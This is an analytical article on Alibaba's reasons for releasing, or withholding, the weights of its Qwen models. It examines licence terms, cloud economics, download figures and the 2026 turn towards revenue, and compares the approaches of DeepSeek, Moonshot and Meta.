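# Alibaba's case for releasing the weights of its Qwen models

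## What Alibaba has opened and what it has kept closed

Alibaba is a Chinese technology group that began in online shopping and now also runs Alibaba Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other businesses. Since 2023 its researchers have built a family of AI models called Qwen (in full, Tongyi Qianwen). The models write text and code, and many versions also interpret images. Alibaba offers some of them as free downloads and sells others only as a service on its cloud. The largest and most capable models have usually been sold only this way.

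Alibaba Cloud reported revenue of 41.6 billion yuan (about $6 billion) for the quarter to March 2026, and AI products brought in 30% of its revenue from customers outside the group. A free Qwen model therefore competes, in principle, with something Alibaba sells.

Three executives have made most of the public case for doing this anyway. Joe Tsai is the group's chairman and Eddie Wu its chief executive, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), a reprint of a company press release. The third, Zhou Jingren, ran the laboratory that built Qwen. *周靖人走下主舞台* (正见TrueView, 2026), a Chinese business column, reports that he moved from chief technology officer of the cloud unit to chief AI architect and then, in June 2026, to chief scientist of the whole group. Alibaba denied rumours that he was leaving. He no longer runs Qwen day to day. The model team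 moved under Wu in the same reorganisation, and Dayiheng Liu now heads the language models, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*.

### What "open" means here

A trained model is stored as files of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training until the model does its job well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without asking Alibaba, and can train it further to make a derivative model. Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 27 billion weights, is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it. Qwen3.7-Max is closed, so customers send text to a server and get text back without ever receiving the files. This arrangement is called model as a service, and providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word.

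Alibaba describes its downloadable models as "open source". Strictly, an open-source system comes with the freedom and the materials to study, change and share all of it, which for an AI model would include a good account of the training data. Alibaba does not provide one. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades AI developers on disclosure, found that the company had not made clear how it acquired the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. "Open-weight" is therefore the more accurate term for every Qwen release discussed here.

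Qwen's downloadable models come under different licences. Many use Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the software with few conditions and no revenue threshold. Others use licences that Alibaba wrote.

### Two product lines

Alibaba launched ModelScope, a site for sharing models, in November 2022, before it had a Qwen model. It released the first Qwen weights, for a 7-billion-parameter model, in August 2023, and a 72-billion-parameter model that December.

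The closed line is nearly as old. Tencent's technology desk recounts its history in 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. By 2024 the Qwen team was already distinguishing its large open model, Qwen-72B, from its large closed ones. It offered Qwen-Max-0428 only through a chat site and an API, the connection by which a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model. Qwen2.5-Max, in January 2025, was closed in the same way. (DeepLearning.AI, an AI education company, dates the Max line from that model in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, which is most of a year too late.)

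Alibaba loosened the licence terms for its open models for a while. In September 2024 it released Qwen2.5-72B under a custom licence, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024), which one licence catalogue files under "Proprietary Free". Most of the smaller Qwen2.5 models had Apache 2.0 licences. In April 2025 Alibaba released all the open Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, the largest with 235 billion parameters.

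Qwen3-Max was never open, although it shares that family's name. When Alibaba Cloud launched it in September 2025 as its "largest and most capable model to date", it directed users to the API and to Qwen Chat. Alibaba continued to release some models openly and keep others closed in 2026. Qwen's list of open releases has a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 in February and two much smaller Qwen3.6 models in April. In May Alibaba Cloud presented Qwen3.7-Max but kept it closed. The model is meant for long multi-step jobs and worked unattended for 35 hours in a company test.

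Alibaba released the weights of a Max model for the first time on 12 August 2026, when it published Qwen3.8-Max. It had previewed the model in July, a few days after its Chinese rival Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, and had promised to release the weights. It began selling the model on its cloud at the start of August. Many Chinese reports date the weight release to the 13th, but 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) explains that ModelScope announced it late the night before. Qwen3.8-27B followed on 14 August under Apache 2.0. By then Alibaba counted more than 460 released Qwen models and over 300,000 derivatives, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026).

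Alibaba launched its next Max model, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026. Customers could use it only through the API, where Alibaba charged $1.50 for every million tokens they sent and $4.50 for every million the model wrote. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports the launch accurately, but its summary contrasts the model with "earlier Qwen flagships", as if those had been open. Alibaba had opened only one earlier Max model, in August, three months before. The closed launch was a return to its usual practice.

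Alibaba could still release the weights of Qwen4-Max, as it did with Qwen3.8-Max about ten days after that model's cloud launch. But nearly three weeks after the launch of Qwen4-Max, on 5 December, there was no sign of published weights for it or any other Qwen4 model. The closest open-weight release is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model from late August. The programmer Simon Willison noted at the time, in a post that quotes Qwen's description (Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*), that it doubles as an "early preview of the architecture used in Qwen4". It gives outsiders the new generation's design in a much smaller model.

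### The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max and the one on the cloud

The model Alibaba released in August differs slightly from the one it sells. The download has its own name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for its 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains 512 small sub-networks and each token passes through only eleven of them. This saves a great deal of computation but no memory, because any of the 512 may be needed for the next token.

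The cloud product, Qwen3.8-Max, builds on the same weights and adds to them. Qwen's model card, the description published alongside the files, sets out the differences:

| | Downloadable version | Cloud version |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Thinking mode (written-out reasoning before each answer) | Always on, at three levels of effort | Optional |
| Context (how much text the model handles at once) | 262,144 tokens, extensible to about 1 million | 1 million tokens by default |
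| Tools | Users connect their own | Alibaba's built-in tools |

Some of these gaps matter more than others. Users can raise the context limit to a million tokens with the settings in *Qwen/Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a deployment guide from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models. Compulsory thinking is a nuisance for anyone with simple questions, since every reply starts with reasoning that takes time and computation. The missing image input is a harder limit, because the guide notes that the files contain no vision components for a user to switch on. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes how Alibaba trained the model to check its own work visually, for instance by looking at a web page it has just built, which the downloaded version cannot do.

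The released weights and the hosted model can also come to differ. In September, according to LiveNews.co.nz, Alibaba announced an updated Qwen3.8-Max whose score on an independent index had risen from 40 to 45 after a month of automated retraining. Weights downloaded in August do not include these improvements. Qwen's list shows no second set of 2.4-trillion-parameter weights, but it also omits Flash-Next, so it may be incomplete.

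Running the model also takes what NVIDIA calls "data-center-scale accelerated compute". At the original 16-bit precision, the weights take up about 4.9 terabytes, and vLLM lists a requirement of 24 NVIDIA B300 chips, which have 268 gigabytes of memory each. Storing the weights less precisely reduces this to 16 chips at 8 bits and 8 chips at 4 bits. The older H200 requires 48 chips at 16 bits, 32 at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. According to Tencent's article, two servers are enough for the 16-bit version, but vLLM's B300 figure works out to three servers with eight chips each.

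Most users of the open Max model will rent it from a hosting company rather than run it themselves, and will benefit mainly from hosts competing on price and privacy. Qwen3.8-27B was probably the more useful release for individuals, because it accepts images, lets the user turn thinking off and, in compressed form, runs on a laptop.

### The Qwen3.8-Max License

Hosting companies are also the businesses that the licence restricts most. Alibaba wrote the Qwen3.8-Max License for the big model instead of using Apache 2.0. The new licence resembles the short, permissive MIT licence with two conditions added (Moonshot had done something similar for Kimi K3). According to 华尔街见闻, the basic grant lets anyone copy, modify, fine-tune, host and redistribute the model, and sell products derived from it.

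One condition requires a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to show the model's name prominently in its interface. The other requires a company in the business of "Model as a Service" or "AI Work Assistant" to get a separate licence from Qwen before any commercial use, once its group's revenue exceeds $50 million over twelve consecutive months. eWeek adds that the licence requirement does not cover internal use or certain single-purpose and non-productivity tools.

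The scope of the permission clause depends on the two quoted terms. The Qwen Community License 1.0, a related license that Qwen attached to Flash-Next two weeks later, defines both in full. Its exemptions match the ones eWeek lists, so its definitions very likely apply here too. Model as a Service means giving outsiders access to run or fine-tune a model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". Merely relaying requests to someone else's hosted model does not count. An AI Work Assistant is a stand-alone product made mainly for coding or office work, and the license's examples are Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork. The permission clause thus covers the two kinds of business in which a licensee would compete directly with Alibaba.

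Three invented firms show how this works out.

The first example is a start-up of twelve people that sells a coding assistant built on the open Max model and earns $3 million a year. Its product is an AI Work Assistant, but it needs no permission because its revenue is below $50 million. It is also well below the display thresholds, and it pays Alibaba nothing. If a large software group bought the start-up, the group's revenue would count and the start-up would need permission. The start-up would be worse off with the smaller Flash-Next, because the Community License, as posted, has no $50 million floor and requires a coding-assistant business of any size to get permission first.

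Suppose a retailer with $30 billion in sales runs the model on its own servers so that staff can search supplier contracts. Its size doesn't matter, because it is in neither of the restricted businesses and the use is internal. If it then puts a shopping assistant on its website, that isn't an AI Work Assistant either. The Community License excludes assistants for fields other than coding and office work, and gives Alibaba's own Taobao shopping assistant as an example. The retailer would only have to display the model's name, and only if the assistant passed 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. But if a sister company rented out AI models, the retailer would need permission for the shopping assistant, because the Community License counts the businesses of affiliates. The contract search still wouldn't need permission, since it is internal.

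The hosting company, which has $2 billion in annual revenue, wants to offer the model to developers through an API. This is a clear case of Model as a Service, so the company must obtain a licence before it sells anything, even if it expects Qwen to bring in very little. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* can be read as applying the $50 million test to the revenue of the service built on the model. Tencent's account refers to group revenue and eWeek's to aggregate revenue, and by either measure the company would exceed the threshold.

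eWeek concludes that any truly successful enterprise will eventually pay Alibaba a toll. That is too broad, as the retailer's case shows. Nor do the published descriptions of the licence set any toll. They require a large host to get permission and leave the price of permission open. The figure of a revenue share comes from elsewhere: Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Alibaba planned to seek a portion of what such companies earn from the model. Some summaries have since merged the two and describe the licence itself as a revenue-sharing agreement. If Alibaba does collect a share, it will be under contracts negotiated one at a time, whose terms outsiders may never see.

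## The reasons Alibaba gives, and how well they hold

Alibaba's executives argue that free models bring customers to Alibaba Cloud, that outside developers improve the technology, and that open release spreads AI beyond a handful of rich companies. Of these three benefits, only the added cloud business is a way for Alibaba to recover the money it spends on the models.

### Free models and paid computing

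Joe Tsai made that argument at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2026. According to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), a company account of the panel, he contrasted firms that only develop models with "full-stack" companies, which own cloud infrastructure, models and applications together. A pure model developer struggles to earn anything from a product it gives away. Alibaba can charge for another layer, and does so, Tsai said, because "people are training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure". (Inference means running a finished model to get answers.)

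For this to work, free weights have to reach more users than a paid model would, and those users have to need computing power. Both seem likely enough. But enough of those users must also buy their computing power from Alibaba, and the profit from those sales must exceed what Alibaba would have made by selling the model. These last two conditions are much less certain.

A firm that translates contracts might train Qwen3.8-27B further on legal language. If the firm runs the model on its own servers, Alibaba earns nothing unless those servers contain chips from T-Head, its semiconductor subsidiary. The firm could instead rent chips from Alibaba. Zhang Liang, a vice president of Alibaba Cloud, described this option on Chinese television in January 2026. He said that customers who can manage computing resources rent them through a platform called PAI and install open models, according to the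 translation in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*. Alibaba then collects rent, but it would collect the same rent if the firm ran another developer's model.

The firm could also use Bailian, Alibaba's platform for hosted models, and pay for the text it processes. Or it could go to a rival host. Qwen3.8-27B has an Apache 2.0 licence, so the rival owes Alibaba nothing. (A large host of the open Max model would need Alibaba's permission, which might come at a price.)

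As a hypothetical example, suppose a closed model would attract 100 customers, each worth $10,000 in profit, for a total of $1 million. Suppose also that 1,000 firms would use the same model if it were free, and that each one that came to Alibaba Cloud would bring in $4,000 in profit. Alibaba would need 250 of them, a quarter of all users, to match the closed model's profit. Firms that would have rented its chips anyway don't count towards the 250.

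Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 53% on the year to 60.97 billion yuan (about $9 billion) in the quarter to September 2026, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan of this. Wu told analysts on the November earnings call that revenue from these products had at least doubled year on year for thirteen quarters running, and that they now made up 49% of the cloud's recurring revenue from outside customers (中财网, *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元*, 2026).

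The cloud unit made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan in the quarter, while the division that contains the model laboratory and the Qwen apps lost 10.5 billion. Cloud profits therefore do not yet cover Alibaba's spending on models and apps. The loss includes the expense of running the consumer app, so it isn't a fair measure of what open weights cost.

Alibaba's account of the Dubai panel presents cloud growth as a result of the full-stack position. The growth has other causes too. 饶 reports that some of the demand comes from AI laboratories training their own models, and more from carmakers, financial firms and biotechnology companies. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), Wu expects computing on domestic chips to become the main source of the cloud's revenue growth. To credit openness, one would have to know how many customers came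 for a free Qwen model and would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but the reported AI revenue doesn't separate them from other customers.

Wu told analysts that demand for computing would exceed supply for the next few years, which also weakens Tsai's argument. If Alibaba can already rent out nearly every chip it has, using free models to attract more customers gains it little beyond some power to raise prices. The company would do better to earn more from each chip, for example by hosting a model that nobody else can offer.

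Qwen3.8-Max is the best evidence that openness doesn't ruin the hosted business. Dayiheng Liu, who heads the Qwen language models, said in September that within two months of its release the model's revenue had grown 8.5-fold over its predecessor's and its token use twelvefold (北京商报, *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款*, 2026). The weights were public for about six weeks of that time. But the predecessor was older as well as closed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of openness. Revenue also grew more slowly than use, so income per token was a little over a quarter lower. Competition from other hosts or Alibaba's own pricing might explain the fall.

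Alibaba Cloud also hosts DeepSeek's models, which is a harder problem for Tsai's argument. In an April 2025 interview, translated in Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, Zhou Jingren said that a complete service has to support several models and let the customer choose. That is sensible for a cloud company, but it means Alibaba can earn computing revenue from open models that others paid to train. Zhou would presumably answer that a cloud and its models have to advance together, since a weak model makes the cloud's AI services less attractive and joint engineering lowers costs. This is a good reason to build Qwen but not much of a reason to release its weights, because Alibaba could tune its data centres around a closed model just as well.

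### Qwen as the "Android" of AI

In his September 2025 keynote at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event, Wu predicted that large models would become the next operating system (Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has a full translation). People would describe what they wanted, and a model would write the software and run it. He called today's practice of sending requests to a model on a distant server "a primitive stage", with poor privacy and no long-term memory, and expected models to move onto every kind of device. Qwen had therefore chosen openness, he said, "aiming to become the 'Android' of the AI era".

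The point about devices is a real argument for downloadable weights, since a closed model on a distant server cannot move into a phone or a car. It mostly supports small models, though. Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max on the day of the speech and kept it closed. (The introduction to the Geopolitechs transcript wrongly calls it open-source.)

Google lets phone makers use Android's core code for free but keeps its app store, maps and other services closed. Most phone makers outside China need those services to sell their phones, so they accept Google's terms. Alibaba's equivalents of these services are its chips, its storage and network designs, its cloud, Bailian and its programming tools. Alibaba also withholds the training data and, usually, its best model.

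The comparison's weak point is that Alibaba's free and paid products are only loosely tied together. An Android phone without Google's app store is hard to sell in Europe, whereas a Qwen model works well without Alibaba Cloud. Zhou conceded in the 2025 interview that the open-source community "inherently cannot be exclusive". Alibaba may be trying to tie its products together more closely. In September 2026 it launched Qwen Intelligence, which *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones* (Zhang, 2026) describes as a "full-stack agentic solution" for smartphone makers. That is closer to Google's bundle of services than any release of weights has been.

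Zhou put more emphasis on research. He said in the same interview that open models let talented people anywhere contribute, and that because the models are free, companies can try them without hesitation and report what they find. He pointed to Spark and Flink, free programs that became industry standards for processing large amounts of data.

But outside programmers can improve those programs directly. If one corrects a fault in Spark's code, every later user gets the correction. Nobody outside Alibaba can add an improvement to Qwen's weights like that. Outsiders make derivative models, and Alibaba gains only if it uses what it learns from their work to train its next model. It may well do so, but the examples in the Pandaily article, such as DeepSeek using Qwen to make some of the smaller versions of its R1 model, mostly show others benefiting from Qwen.

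Alibaba can show how many people download its models. The two latest figures in the table come from Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) and 第一财经's *蔡崇信最新发声* (2026), which reports a speech by Tsai.

| Date | Downloads | Derivative models | Origin of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 300 million | over 100,000 | Pandaily; downloads combine Hugging Face, ModelScope and similar sites |
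| September 2025 | over 600 million | over 170,000 | Wu's keynote, no method given |
| January 2026 | over 700 million | about 180,000 | Television host for downloads, Zhou for derivatives |
| February 2026 | over 1 billion | over 200,000 | Alibaba, no method given |
| August 2026 | over 3 billion | over 300,000 | Alibaba statement, in Rai |
| November 2026 | over 4 billion | not given | Tsai's speech, in 第一财经 |

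These numbers don't form a consistent series. Rai writes that Qwen gained its 3 billion downloads "in the past six months". Added to February's 1 billion, that would have made 4 billion in August, yet Tsai was still giving "over 4 billion" in November, so the 3 billion was more likely a running total. Rai also compares it with 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta, but those are 2026 counts from Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, while the Qwen figure is Alibaba's own tally. Qwen's lead is probably real, since Hugging Face itself called the family "one of the largest foundations of the open AI ecosystem", but the ratio between these figures is a poor measure of its size.

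Download counts also don't measure how many people use the models. An automated system may fetch the same files every time it starts, while a large company may fetch them once and serve a million people. Derivative counts can include compressed copies and abandoned experiments. They also leave out private work because, as Zhou noted, the total covers only models that developers report to the community. None of these figures shows whether anyone paid Alibaba.

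Zhou also said that keeping models closed was the riskier choice, because open technology "will at least catch up with closed-source" and often develops faster. By late 2026 this prediction had come true on some tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2, ahead of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Qwen4-Max at 48.5. These scores come from Alibaba's launch charts for Qwen4-Max, as reported by Stan.

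On broader measures the best closed models were still well ahead. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its general index in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 2026). An update raised Qwen3.8-Max's score from 40 to 45, but the weights released in August predate it. The gap between closed and open models is smaller than these scores suggest, because Kimi K3.1, another open model, is stronger than the open Qwen. Zhou set no date for the prediction, so it may still come true.

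But it would not settle what Alibaba should do. A company loses little by releasing a model that open models have already caught up with, because it could charge little extra for keeping it closed, but if the model is still ahead, that lead is what customers pay for. Zhou's reasoning therefore fits a policy of opening most models and holding back the best, which is roughly what Alibaba has done. It fits the decision to hold back Qwen4-Max less well. According to a Korean summary, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), the new model came first on only four of the sixteen benchmarks in Alibaba's launch post, and Kimi K3.1 was among the models ahead of it on others. Its efficiency may have been more worth protecting. The average cost of a task on Alibaba's internal test fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max, and rival hosts could share that advantage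 if they had the weights.

### AI for everyone, except the largest model

Tsai has argued for years that wide use matters more than technical brilliance. At the University of Hong Kong in November 2025, he said that adoption was the true measure of AI's success and that open source was essential to it (HKU, *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai Spoke on Technological Drivers of China’s Economic Growth*, 2025). He went further at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026, saying that only open source could make AI widespread. He said it cut research costs for small companies, was especially valuable for smaller languages and developing countries, and kept AI from belonging to a few technological powers (三言财经, *蔡崇信：AI只有开源开放，才能普惠普及*, 2026).

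Zhou had made a similar point on television in January. He said that few companies can afford the computing power needed to develop advanced AI, and that a technology this important "shouldn't be owned by only a few players".

Two customers on the same programme explained what they got from open models. Qian Dongqi, chairman of the robot-vacuum maker Ecovacs, valued the security and the freedom to adapt Qwen and run some of it locally. Wang Qian, who founded a robotics company, said his firm builds its own model for the physical world and takes the language and some of the vision from Qwen, which it could not do with a closed model. The programme was celebrating Qwen's success, so its guests were unlikely to complain, but even a very cheap hosted model can't provide these benefits.

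Thirteen days after Tsai's speech in Wuzhen, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. The claim about cost still holds fairly well, because a small company in Jakarta can do a lot with small and medium-sized models. Alibaba plans to release those versions of Qwen4 one after another, and Qwen4-Max itself is cheaper to use than its predecessor, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.

Zhou's claim about ownership is harder to reconcile with the launch. A business that relies on Qwen4-Max has no copy to fall back on if Alibaba raises the price, alters the model or withdraws it. Few customers could run a model of that size themselves, but public weights would let them switch hosts, and Alibaba has already paid the training cost that worried Zhou. The older Max model remains available, so the concentration is far from total. But Zhou's reasoning implies that the most capable Qwen model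 most needs to be open.

### The turn to revenue in 2026

The dispute inside Alibaba in early 2026 was about money. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and a prominent advocate of open models, left the company. In March Wu formed the Alibaba Token Hub, a unit that combines model training with the company's consumer and business applications. It was meant to make money from them faster, according to the Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, published in April.

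The newspaper drew on a staff memo and several unnamed people. It reported that senior managers had pressed Lin about the resources going into open models, especially after the Chinese laboratories MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot released models that beat Qwen at coding. One person familiar with Alibaba's strategy said Lin's team cared too much about rankings and open source, "which doesn't provide value for the cloud business".

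That directly contradicts what Tsai had told the Dubai audience two months earlier. Alibaba's revenue mix may explain how both views could exist in one company. By the newspaper's figures, most of its AI-related cloud revenue came from renting out chips, while model as a service brought in only a small share, at low margins. Free models can plausibly help the rental business, but they have no obvious benefit for model as a service, which Wu had just told investors would become a key driver of the cloud division.

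In the Financial Times article, the assurance that Alibaba would keep releasing advanced open models "in some areas" came from the same unnamed person, and the company declined to comment. Some later accounts nonetheless credit Alibaba with a promise to stay open. The closest on-the-record statements are the speeches that Tsai and Dayiheng Liu gave in Wuzhen on the same day. *刘大一恒谈AI开源* (刘, 2026) reports that Liu gave faster innovation and wide access as his personal reasons for valuing openness. As reported, neither speech committed Alibaba to opening its best model.

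In August, Alibaba released the weights of a Max model for the first time, several months after managers had supposedly lost patience with free releases. So the company also did not move steadily towards closed models after April.

Wu's recent speeches have been mostly about supply. At the September 2026 Apsara Conference he spoke of "turning intelligence into a commodity supplied at scale", and named models, chips and the cloud as its three foundations. 李 (2026) recounts in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* that Wu compared the task to building power stations and a grid before anyone knew which appliances would follow. In his prepared remarks on the November earnings call, Wu covered Qwen4-Max, the chips and the apps, but did not mention open source. He repeated a target of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers in 2030, at a margin above 20%, compared with 14.5% in the latest quarter.

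Discussing whether applications or models would matter more, he said that an app without a distinctive, stronger model of its own may not keep its users, and that apps sharing the same underlying model are easy to replace (每经网's *阿里巴巴吴泳铭* (2026)). This is hard to reconcile with the Android comparison. If Qwen is a free base for everyone's apps, those apps are easy to replace, and Alibaba's own apps avoid the problem only if they have a model that others can't get.

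Neither Wu's prepared remarks nor the published summaries of the launch give a reason for withholding the weights of Qwen4-Max. His comment about apps comes closest, although he was not talking about the weights. It would explain a policy of opening the smaller Qwen4 models while keeping the largest for Alibaba's own products, and the margin target is consistent with the same policy. Both explanations are inferences, and the August release shows how quickly the policy can change.

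## How DeepSeek, Meta and the closed laboratories differ

Tsai's argument for open models depends on having a cloud business that benefits from them. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that became famous for its R1 model in early 2025, has no cloud business, yet it releases its models on less restrictive terms than Alibaba does. Google has one of the world's largest cloud businesses but keeps its best models closed, so owning a cloud business can't fully explain why a company releases its models.

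### DeepSeek gives away its main product

DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets any company host a model and sell access to it without asking or paying. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, defended this at a long meeting with investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, published the text but warned that speech-recognition software and AI had produced it, that it did not mark who was speaking, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek did not respond to a request to verify a similar transcript. The wording is therefore unreliable, though the main points match how DeepSeek has behaved.

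Liang's main reason for openness was the company's purpose. He said that DeepSeek's staff had joined to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and make it useful to everyone, and that openness helps hold them together. He contrasted this with Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, whose openness seemed forced to him.

He also argued on commercial grounds that a software company with a market of a few billion dollars a year would lose most of it by opening its product, but that AI might one day make up a tenth of the economy. No company could keep that much for itself, he said, and a company is more likely to succeed if it limits its own share. This is a good reason not to plan for a monopoly, but it doesn't show that publishing weights wins a company a larger share. OpenAI and Anthropic have built big businesses without a monopoly while keeping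 their best models closed.

Liang gave a more specific answer to the problem of rival hosts. He said that others can download the model, but few have the skill or the will to run it as cheaply. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), his only worry was that they wouldn't manage to deploy it at all. DeepSeek sets its API prices so that a batch of servers pays for itself in about ten months. Liang thought that Alibaba's and Tencent's costs were probably several times higher than DeepSeek's. If so, a host that matches DeepSeek's price makes little or no profit, and DeepSeek doesn't need a licence clause to keep hosts away.

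DeepSeek has since given away some of its advantage in cheaper serving too. In October it open-sourced DeepInfer, the software that runs its own large-scale service, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026). The release suggests that DeepSeek does not rely only on cheaper serving.

In the 2025 interview that Pandaily translated, Zhou Jingren said that DeepSeek appeared to have computing power, infrastructure and models, but that these did not add up to a complete cloud service. Business customers need capacity that grows and shrinks with demand, and guarantees about speed, stability and security. DeepSeek had just announced a profit equal to 545% of the cost of serving its models (a gross margin of about 85%). Zhou called this an idealised calculation, because a real cloud can't turn customers away or give them worse service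 at busy times. He was talking about a rival, but Liang's reported remarks are consistent with his view. According to 凤凰网's summary of the investor meeting, Liang said that selling API access isn't all that attractive, and that DeepSeek has almost no customer service and no need for a sales force.

Liang said that about $1 billion a year in recurring revenue would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, which implies that the company was not yet earning that much. Investors make up the difference. DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised about 51 billion yuan (roughly $7.5 billion), including about 20 billion from Liang himself. 孔 (2026) writes in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* that a second round had reportedly attracted 100 billion yuan by October, and that the company was preparing to file for a stock-market listing at the end of 2026. Liang can hold down prices as long as his investors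 agree to it, but public shareholders may be less patient.

Liang told the May meeting that DeepSeek's strongest models would probably stay open, and that it would not release a weaker version while keeping a better one inside. A policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December allows exactly that. It repeats the commitment to open weights but requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones, in four areas of risk such as cyberattacks:

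- **L1**, weaker than the best downloadable model: DeepSeek can release the weights under its standard procedure.
- **L2**, at least as strong as the best downloadable model but short of the leading closed ones: release requires extra testing, measures to reduce the risk and the approval of an ethics committee.
- **L3**, level with the leading closed models or ahead of them: release also requires a documented margin of safety below the danger thresholds.

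These levels depend on how a model compares with others. A new DeepSeek model that finds software flaws better than any downloadable model, but not as well as the best closed ones, would be L2 for cyberattacks. If Moonshot then published a stronger model, the DeepSeek model would drop to L1 in that area without having changed. The rule therefore makes release easier the further a developer's model trails its competitors.

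### Moonshot makes large hosts negotiate

Moonshot also publishes its largest models, but it has moved away from free hosting. Its K2 licence of July 2025 added one condition to the MIT terms, requiring very large products to display the model's name. The K3 licence of July 2026 goes further, and Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot no longer calls it a modified MIT licence. He also credits the company for describing K3 as "open weight" rather than open source.

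The new condition applies to any company that runs a model-as-a-service business if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue over any twelve consecutive months. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, such a company must reach a separate agreement before it uses the model "for any commercial purpose". As in Alibaba's licence, the whole group's revenue counts and internal use is exempt. Use through Moonshot's own products or a host it has certified is also exempt.

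Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud that resells models is already above it, so in practice nearly every host has to deal with Moonshot. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* reports that the company has sought 30% of the revenue from K3 on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds. The article doubts whether the deals will happen, since US policy or disputes over access to usage data could stop them. At K3's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, Moonshot would receive $4.50 and the host would have $10.50 left for chips, power and profit.

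Alibaba published its own licence for Qwen3.8-Max sixteen days after Moonshot released the K3 weights. Its revenue threshold of $50 million is higher than Moonshot's, but its clause also covers coding and office assistants, which Moonshot's doesn't mention. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) lists Alibaba among Moonshot's backers. Both companies offer weights that are free for most users and negotiable for large hosts, but DeepSeek still uses MIT terms, so Chinese laboratories don't all share this approach.

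### Meta's case for openness, and its retreat

Meta made the best-known Western case for open models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the open letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that had displaced the closed versions of Unix. Meta wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's platform the way its phone apps depended on Apple's rules, and it hoped that outside developers would make Llama the industry standard.

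Zuckerberg also wrote in the letter that releasing Llama would not undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed developer's, because Meta did not depend on selling access to models. Advertising paid for the research. Zuckerberg's argument is similar to Tsai's, except that Meta had no cloud business through which to charge Llama's users, so its return had to come from cheaper tools and better products of its own.

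Even then, Meta's openness had limits. The Llama licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which in effect meant Meta's largest rivals. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that he had not committed to releasing everything. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in the spring of 2025, and that July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, but withheld the weights and said only that it hoped to open later versions. The Llama models already released remain available to download.

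Advertising still paid for Meta's research when it changed course, so the financial half of the 2024 argument still held. But Meta had become less willing to give away a costly new model, which suggests that the argument had only ever shown that Meta could afford to release its models openly.

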